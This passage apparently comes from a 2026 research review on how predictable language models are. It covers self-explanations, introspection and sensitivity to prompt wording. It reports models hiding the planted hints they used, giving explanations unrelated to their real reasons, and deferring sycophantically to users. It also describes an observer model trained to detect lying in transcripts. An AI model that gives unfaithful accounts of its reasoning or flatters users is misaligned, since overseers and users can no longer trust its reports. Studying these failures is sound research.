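The training also carried over to planted cues, which it had not covered. In one test, users described a personal conflict, said who they thought was to blame, and asked for a verdict. The researchers then asked the model whether its verdict would change without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards it said yes in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of those where it wouldn't. On exam questions with cues such as a professor's supposed answer, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still often predicted changes that would not happen.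 Even after training, Qwen3.5-397B missed most changes, recognising only 11% of the changed verdicts and 45% of the changed exam answers. Training the models to explain the causes in their own words gave mixed results, and the explanations misled the strongest readers.

A model that predicts itself well might have privileged access, which is information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Or it might only have learned its habits from the training data, as any other model could. To distinguish these explanations, Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then on the same claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Earlier studies with planted cues had different results, and one found privileged access in this same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the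 effect may be fragile, or that it may take more data to appear across a wide range of behaviours.

A newer experiment, reported in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), provides evidence to the contrary. Researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that shares the model's weights and answers questions about what the model did or will do. Part of the training used CHIVE-style edits. In tests of detecting sycophancy, lying and other misbehaviour in the model's transcripts, the observer averaged an AUC of 0.907. Two larger models from other developers, trained on the same data, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

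The gap is large, but privileged access may not explain all of it. An outside model with no such training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts, so the two trained outsiders were weak baselines. The tasks also differ. The observer judged responses the model had already produced and could use activations from the whole conversation, whereas a model predicting the effect of an edit has not processed the edited prompt and so has no activations from it.

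## Do a model's own explanations help others predict it?

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask it. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it gave an output. A self-explanation takes almost no effort to get and requires no access to the model's activations. But it is also generated text, and a model that has learned to write like people can produce a plausible reason even if that reason had nothing to do with the answer.

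In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples in which the correct answer always came first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models followed the pattern, but when asked to explain their choices, they generally gave other justifications without mentioning it. In other tests, researchers planted hints about the answer. Models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the text that some models write before answering. Anyone who believed these explanations would expect the answer to stay the same if the hint were removed.

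In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Yanda Chen and colleagues were the first to test the counterfactual simulatability of free-form explanations, or how well an explanation helps people predict a model's answers to related questions. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it led to a wrong prediction.

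On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, human readers' predictions matched the model's answers about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the predictions (about 0.02), although different people's ratings correlated at about 0.38. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

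The readers never made predictions without explanations, so a figure like 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. The models answered about 76% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts and ignored the explanations might have done nearly as well.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply the missing control. An observer predicts the model's answer to an altered question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the observer's accuracy, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

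$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose the observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed a net 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same score. If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64, the score is −0.20, which means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse. Dividing by the largest possible gain magnifies noise when the observer is already accurate. At a starting accuracy of 0.95, a chance difference of one percentage point changes the NSG by 0.20.

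Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned each row of seven public datasets into a short description and a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The other five datasets covered diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For the altered question they used another real row that differed in at most two features, because invented edits often produce medically impossible patients. This gave 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset. Five other language models acted as observers, and the results are averaged over them.

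| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

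Explanations helped for all 18 models, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. Within the Qwen family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. Chance variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining error. An observer who always knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 91%, compared with the 35% achieved using the explanations.

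The averages combine very different results across subjects. The NSG was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG there was −30%.

In one dilemma, for example, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 should have continued straight again under the same principle, but it swerved. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle can't have determined its choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly here.

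Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. The label is a little too strong, because it also covers explanations that merely failed to help observers who would have been wrong anyway. In the income data, changes to education made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes to race, sex or age did not, so the errors do not look like an effort to hide prejudice.

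### People gained confidence but little accuracy

All the observers in that study were language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used people as well. Hong and Roth returned to StrategyQA and produced seven sets of follow-up questions, each in a different way. Language models wrote three of the sets. The other four came from specific kinds of edit, such as changing "all" to "some", replacing a key term with a related one, or adding a relevant fact.

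Explanations raised a weaker model judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of this gain may have come from the judges being more willing to answer, since they first decided whether they had enough information to infer an answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on questions with an added fact. That is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that declining to guess counted as an error.

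The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each condition, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is roughly five points either way, so the true gain could be zero. Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helping people, which is more than these numbers support. The rise in confidence is much clearer, and it is a problem if accuracy doesn't rise with it.

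The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. People did well when the explanation gave a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The model didn't, as the participant had correctly guessed before seeing the explanation.

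A model judge's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had earlier found better agreement, with GPT-4 agreeing with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they had asked a narrower question about what an explanation logically implied. People may therefore not get the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with models.

### Attribution scores put into words

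Besides a model's self-explanations, an observer might read other information, such as feature attributions. Hong and Roth compared the two in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They gave three small open models a Wikipedia passage and a question about it, then used a SHAP-based method to score each sentence and word in the passage. A template turned the highest scores into plain statements that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence or word. In another version, a language model rewrote this information more fluently.

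The judge had to predict the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions for Llama-3-8B across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation shown to the judge | GPT-5-mini as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | +24.0 | +17.9 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
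| Highest-scoring sentence and word | +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The attribution method found useful sentences, since a random sentence gave GPT-5-mini a gain of only 4.5 points. But the ranking doesn't show that attributions explain a model better than its own justifications do. The judge's prompt included both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so a sentence copied from the passage could help the judge answer the follow-up question on its own. Step-by-step reasoning also tends to quote the passage, while a single word gives the judge very little of it.

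An experiment with swapped explanations supports this reading. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama.

Other studies don't find that reasoning written before the answer is generally more informative. Chen and colleagues, and Hong and Roth in their StrategyQA experiment, saw no clear difference between that reasoning and explanations written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' final explanations were more useful than their reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. The advantage of reasoning written first in the passage experiment may come mainly from the missing passage.

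### Rewarding explanations that predict

If a judge can score explanations by how well they predict a model's behaviour, developers can use the score as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models of up to 235 billion parameters this way. In the main version of the method, they added a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and ran the model with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the first model's reasoning from the run with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue.

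The reasoning becomes a positive training example if the simulator is right and a negative one if it is wrong. When the simulator is wrong, the model also gets up to ten attempts to rewrite the reasoning so that the simulator succeeds. Training then makes the positive examples more likely and the negative ones less likely. Rewriting is important because if a model never mentions a cue, ordinary trial-and-error training has little to reward. With rewriting, training took two hours to reach a level that took more than ten hours with trial and error alone.

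One test question asked whether a woman was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband had been saving. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered yes. When the user added "I think the answer is no", it switched to no and argued that the offence was minor. After training, it first argued for yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The training made the model's deference visible without removing it, as Hase and Potts intended.

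They score the results with the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not cue-driven. A model that attributed every answer to the cue would have perfect recall but zero specificity, so its G-mean would be zero. Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On a logic dataset, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking models for faithful reasoning was much less effective, even when the prompt described the test.

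Training helped far less on general follow-up questions, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, where it improved the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without its reasoning, not from better reasoning. The 2-point gain in accuracy can't be compared directly with the 35-point gain in G-mean, but general follow-ups are harder. With a planted cue, the model only has to learn to mention one kind of influence, whereas its answer to a general follow-up may depend on anything it knows or believes. Hase and Potts also made the general questions harder on purpose by choosing ones on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer.

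The training had narrow effects. Training on cues did not improve performance on general follow-ups, nor did training on general follow-ups help with cues, although Karvonen and colleagues' training on ordinary prompt edits did carry over to planted cues. Training on cues also barely helped with cues against an option, such as a fake code comment marking an answer as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

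Mayne and colleagues expect tests with planted cues to become less informative as models learn to ignore the cues. Open models haven't fully learned to do this. The training cues still changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to exam questions 35% of the time.

### Judges that don't need the explanation

These studies depend on a model judge using the explanation to predict another model's outputs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show that a judge can score well without using the explanation this way. Their judges saw example predictions from text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography, along with explanations. The judges then predicted the classifiers' outputs for new texts.

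The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a judge who always chose the correct label would predict its output 50% of the time. Judges who saw only the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if they were right on every text the classifier labeled correctly, a score of 70% would require them to match 40% of its errors, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably some texts mislead the judge and the classifier in the same way. Explanations added little to these scores, except on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the judges couldn't solve the task themselves. Telling the judge to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

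Researchers had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0". The judge then can't answer from general knowledge until it learns what the label means, but an explanation can reveal the meaning. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only names the class, such as revealing that Class_0 means "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method of its type, although it contains no information about how the classifier works.

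The judges in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may use explanations better. The same shortcuts could still affect any study that reports only a judge's accuracy.

The baseline in NSG removes the first of these faults, because if an observer can solve a heart-disease case without help, its knowledge counts equally in both conditions and cancels out. The answers have their ordinary names, so the problem with hidden labels doesn't arise. The observer also sees both patients' full descriptions, so an explanation can't supply missing facts about the case as it could in the passage experiment.

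Other faults remain. An explanation might improve the observer's general judgement about heart disease, which would help it predict any competent model, or it might correct a bad habit of the observer's. When the model had kept its original answer, the observer Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of the explanation, but another observer may not have the habit. Gemini 3 Flash made this mistake only 17% of the time without explanations, and explanations raised its overall accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 11.9 for Qwen3-32B. By the NSG formula, that is about 23% of the possible gain for Gemini and 34% for Qwen.

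A low score is also ambiguous, because the observer may have ignored a good explanation. NSG therefore depends on the observer as well as the explanation. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores, because the five observers largely agreed on which models had the more useful explanations.

### Does a model know something about itself that others don't?

Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the gain was generic by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family.

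| Family explained | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

For every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict it better than a different model's explanations did. The differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. A different model's explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit, and observers were right roughly 70% of the time without any explanation, so using a model's own explanations instead of another model's led to only about one more correct prediction per hundred.

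Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of the privileged access that Karvonen and colleagues also looked for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this idea as one justification for using models to interpret themselves. The swap test doesn't quite establish privileged access, because the other models were explaining their own answers, and nobody had shown them examples of the first model's behaviour or asked them to explain it. Suppose GPT-5.2 and Claude both predict that an employee will leave, but GPT-5.2 bases its prediction on short tenure and Claude on low pay. GPT-5.2's explanation will be a better guide to GPT-5.2, but an outsider who had seen its predictions for a few hundred employees might also have noticed the emphasis on tenure.

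In a stronger test, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same information to make the same predictions. The models predicted themselves better than the others predicted them. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models to predict the effects of edits to ordinary prompts.

Siyuan Song and colleagues found no evidence of introspection in two further tests. They asked models about their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), another model could infer the temperature just as accurately from the prompt and the generated text. They also compared models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. *Identifying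 Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that similarity between models largely explained any advantage models had in predicting themselves. Because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, its judgements can match its own probabilities without introspection.

| Experiment | What the model had to report | What the outsider had | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
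| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for its answer | Its own reasons for the same answer | Small |
| Binder and colleagues | Its behaviour in hypothetical situations | Training on the same behaviour | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change its behaviour | Training on the same cases | None |
| Song and colleagues | Its sampling temperature | The prompt and the generated text | None |

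These results are compatible because the tasks and the outsiders differ. A model's text contains the evidence an outsider needs to infer its temperature, but its answer to a hypothetical question may depend on details that no reasonable number of examples would reveal.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily a test of introspection can give a false positive. In an earlier experiment, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, and seemed to do so by sensing its own activations. But a simple classifier did as well or better using only the words' initial numerical codes, before any of the network's layers had processed them. The labels mostly tracked something visible in the text, such as whether a sentence described wrongdoing. When Singh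 and colleagues used labels with no such connection, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic directly altered Claude models' activations to push them towards a concept, then asked whether the models noticed. Noticing does require access to internal information, since the prompt is unchanged. Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed a model towards the same concept through the prompt alone. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than a change to their activations. The researchers could not repeat the test on the Claude models because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

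Singh and colleagues say a model introspects only if it has privileged access and also represents its own internal states as such, rather than merely using them. A model can predict its own behavior without representing its states this way. As they point out, Binder's models may have done so by running the hypothetical question through their ordinary processing and reporting the result.

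## How much do outputs change when only the wording changes?

When people reword a question for a language model, they usually expect the same answer. They can predict this without an explanation because they know the meaning hasn't changed. A meaning-preserving perturbation therefore tests one of the easiest predictions to make about a system.

### Invariance and directional tests

CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, includes invariance tests and directional tests. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as correcting a typo, while a directional test makes one that should move the output in a known direction, such as adding a complaint to a review. That year, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test questions, usually changing the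 correct answer. Models that did well on the original questions often did much worse on the edited ones.

A model that ignores its input, such as the constant model that labels every review positive, scores well on invariance tests alone. The table compares the constant model, assumed to give every review a score of 1, with the film-review model.

| Edit to "Great cast, slow plot" | Required result | Film-review model | Constant model |
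|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "cast" with "actors" | same label | pass | pass |
| Replace "great" with "excellent" | same label | fail | pass |
| Omit "slow" | higher score | pass | fail |
| Replace "slow" with "dull" | lower score | pass | fail |

The constant model passes both invariance tests, while the more useful model fails one. The constant model fails the directional tests, but only because they require the score to change. One of CheckList's examples requires only that adding an insult to a tweet not make its rating more positive, so a constant model would pass it.

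### Brittlebench

Most large studies of wording use invariance tests. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four kinds of perturbation to eight existing benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. Word-level edits add typos or spaces, split or merge words, and delete common words such as "of". Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or new lines at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement. For paraphrasing, GPT-4o rewrites the question. Some edits are heavy. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo.

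Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps everything needed to reach it. They checked this for the four riskiest edits: typos, merged words, split words and deleted common words. For each edit on each multiple-choice benchmark, three experts labelled 35 examples and GPT-5 labelled 100. GPT-5 judged that the meaning had changed in 5 of its 2,400 examples, for instance where an edit had broken up the phrase "greater than", so the reported rate of preserved meaning is 99.8%.

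That rate may be too high. The experts and GPT-5 disagreed on 6% of labels, and since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, the experts probably flagged most of the disputed examples. If the edits damaged several percent of the questions, that would explain part of the accuracy that models lost.

### Difficulty or wording?

A model can get a question wrong because it is hard or because of how someone phrased it. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues record *Y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, for every question *D* under every wording *P*. They then split the variance:

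$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(E_P[Y \mid D]\bigr) + E_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr]$$

The first term measures how much the share of correct answers varies from question to question. The second measures how much correctness varies between wordings of the same question, averaged over the questions.

Suppose a model answers two questions, each in four wordings.

| Question | Answers in four wordings | Share correct | Variance between wordings |
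|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, right, right | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two questions' shares of right answers, 1.0 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from their average, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance between wordings of the same question averages (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. These two parts add up to the total, and wording accounts for two thirds of it. Romanou and colleagues call this fraction the brittleness score.

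The brittleness score is useful only alongside accuracy. Because the score is a fraction of variance, it can be high for a very accurate model. If a model answered 99 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the last one correctly in half its wordings, its accuracy would be 99.5%, but about half of its variance would come from wording. A model that answered A to every multiple-choice question would have a score of zero. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and more than a quarter for the two commercial models.

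### How much accuracy the models lost

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging edit of its kind.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
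| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of up to about 21%, comes from putting quotation marks around the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. This is an extreme case, since the same edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score by less than 2 points. Word-level edits lowered scores more consistently, by between 6 and 10 points for every model. The averages are also imprecise because they cover only six benchmarks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level loss runs from 4 to 17 points.

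Paraphrasing had a mild effect on every model except GPT-5, and it slightly improved the accuracy of two Llama models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewriting may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. People who reword questions themselves may therefore not get the same result.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change, including two neighbours swapping places. The rank correlation is 1 when the order stays the same, and one swap of neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 for thirteen of the fifteen edits, so most changes were small. The other two, quotation marks and new lines, changed the order more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

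Combining edits usually lowered performance further. Some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, by about 45 points, and the order of the two edits affected the size of the drop. On programming tasks, word-level edits reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37% to 1%, because the model copied the broken words into its code, which then wouldn't run.

### Later models

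GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are more than a year old, and the tests of later models are narrower. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. In a tenth of the words, one letter was replaced with its neighbour on the keyboard. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, but with only 400 questions, the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three word-level edits, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

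Open-ended tasks can be sensitive to wording too. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invent a creature from another planet and are scored on how far it departs from familiar life. Across six wordings of the request, with changes such as "picture" for "imagine" or "organism" for "creature", Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6.

Other researchers have found small effects. Six models in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) lost 0.6 to 1.8 points on average under heavy surface changes to French text. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in how four models resolved 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. That result concerns the overall rate of each choice, which can stay level if about as many individual answers flip one way as the other.

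### Wording or chance?

Brittlebench includes only one response to each wording, so it can't fully separate the effect of wording from randomness in the model's answers. In the two-question example, the model got the second question right in two of four wordings. Those two wordings might always work and the other two always fail, or the model might have a 50% chance of answering correctly whatever the wording. In the second case, four copies of the same prompt would often produce two correct answers as well. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and treat their estimate of the wording effect as an upper limit. They ran Claude at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness by making the model choose its most likely next token, but some usually remains in models that researchers can reach only through a company's servers.

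Researchers can measure how much outputs vary by chance by repeating the unchanged prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends this and adds a second control for testing a particular edit, such as a change in a patient's gender. In this control, a language model writes a neutral paraphrase of the prompt that changes about the same share of tokens as the edit. If the answer changes no more often after the gender edit than after the paraphrase, the tester has no evidence that gender made the difference.

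### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

A scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors explain much of the sensitivity to wording earlier researchers reported. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks using 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. One common scoring method counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, regardless of what the model writes. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

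Only the crude automatic scoring methods had this problem. On mathematics questions, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

Model judges are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low consistency when researchers rephrased the judges' instructions. Hua and colleagues guarded against this by repeating part of the test with a second judge and having people mark 600 answers per benchmark. Both checks supported their scores.

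By the human marks, models answered 27% of the questions correctly with some templates and wrongly with others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of stability, and average accuracy was stable, because answers that became wrong were offset by others that became right. But for someone who asks a single question, whether the answer is correct may still depend on the wording. The models always chose their most likely next token, so chance can't explain much of this variation. The artefact explanation therefore accounts for many of the large swings in benchmark scores, but it doesn't explain much of the sensitivity of individual answers.

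Scoring probably affects Brittlebench's results as well. Its models write out their answers, but a program accepts only those inside a required marker. When the prompt contained worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Presumably, many of its responses contained no answer the program could read. Such responses would fail in software that depends on the format, but they don't show that the model chose the wrong option.

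### A test on medical advice

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three yes-or-no decisions about patients: whether they should look after themselves at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they should have a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the case descriptions by swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the language more colourful, or making the patient sound less certain. The researchers left cases where gender was medically relevant out of the gender edits. They ran each model three times per description and took the majority answer, which reduces the effect of chance.

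The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original description. GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell 10 points when the language was colourful. Rewriting might have accidentally changed the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite.

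| | Change in accuracy after rewriting, in points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

Selecting cases this way favours the physicians, because their majority can't change, so the table doesn't compare them fairly with the models. It does show that models changed their advice in cases where physicians saw no reason to. MedGemma was the most stable of the five models but had the lowest accuracy on the original descriptions, so a hospital that chose a model by either measure alone could choose badly. All five models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

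### Why wording matters

The best-supported explanation for the effect of typos is that they split words into rarer tokens. A model usually reads a common word as one token, but it reads a misspelling such as "expkains" as several. Zhu and colleagues compared typos with filler words such as "um", which lengthen a prompt without breaking up its words. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters. With filler words it was 84.0%, so the extra length was not the cause.

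They then intervened inside four smaller models while the models processed misspelled problems. Restoring the attention pattern (how much each token draws on the others) from the correctly spelled version did not help and often made accuracy worse. Restoring the original token content gave a clear improvement in only one model. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four. Misspellings therefore seem to lower accuracy by changing both the token content and the attention pattern.

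The harm a typo does depends on where it falls. In problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, breaking up words in that sentence lowered scores by 2.5 points, while breaking up words in the relevant part lowered them by 21. When swapped characters altered a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when the swaps left numbers intact. But turning 48 into 84 changes the problem's meaning as well as its wording, so the model may have correctly solved the problem it was given. A spelling checker can't repair such an error, because 84 is also a valid number.

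Broken words can't explain why a model responds differently to two correctly spelled versions of a question. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at the hidden state *h*, from which a model computes its next token. For two similar prompts, the difference in the log probability of token *y* is approximately limited by

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

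where π(*y*) is the probability of the token, the first factor is how steeply its logarithm changes with *h*, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. An image classifier that they examined drew pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 to about 70, so the limit rose too.

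A high limit on the difference in outputs doesn't mean the difference is large. Hidden states also tend to contain larger numbers in later layers, which may explain part of the growing distance. In a more direct test, Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at one layer, and sensitivity fell. This supports their account, although making the states equal should bring the outputs closer whatever had made them differ. The models they tested had at most 4 billion parameters.

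Vague requests may add to the problem, because they leave a model more ways to respond. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected one model's responses to 12,000 instructions, each with ten rewrites, and had another model score the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had more consistent scores. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since scores close to 100 have little room to vary, and some of the rewrites deliberately added ambiguity or unrelated text. Xie and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment in which a program replaced general language with technical terms and explicit instructions, for example turning "check the inputs" into "validate function parameters". On coding tasks, this reduced the variation in scores by 41% without lowering the average. Users can therefore make a model's responses more predictable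 by writing more specific prompts. *Position* (2026) proposes training models to respond consistently to prompts with the same meaning.

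## How predictable are AI agents from one run to the next?

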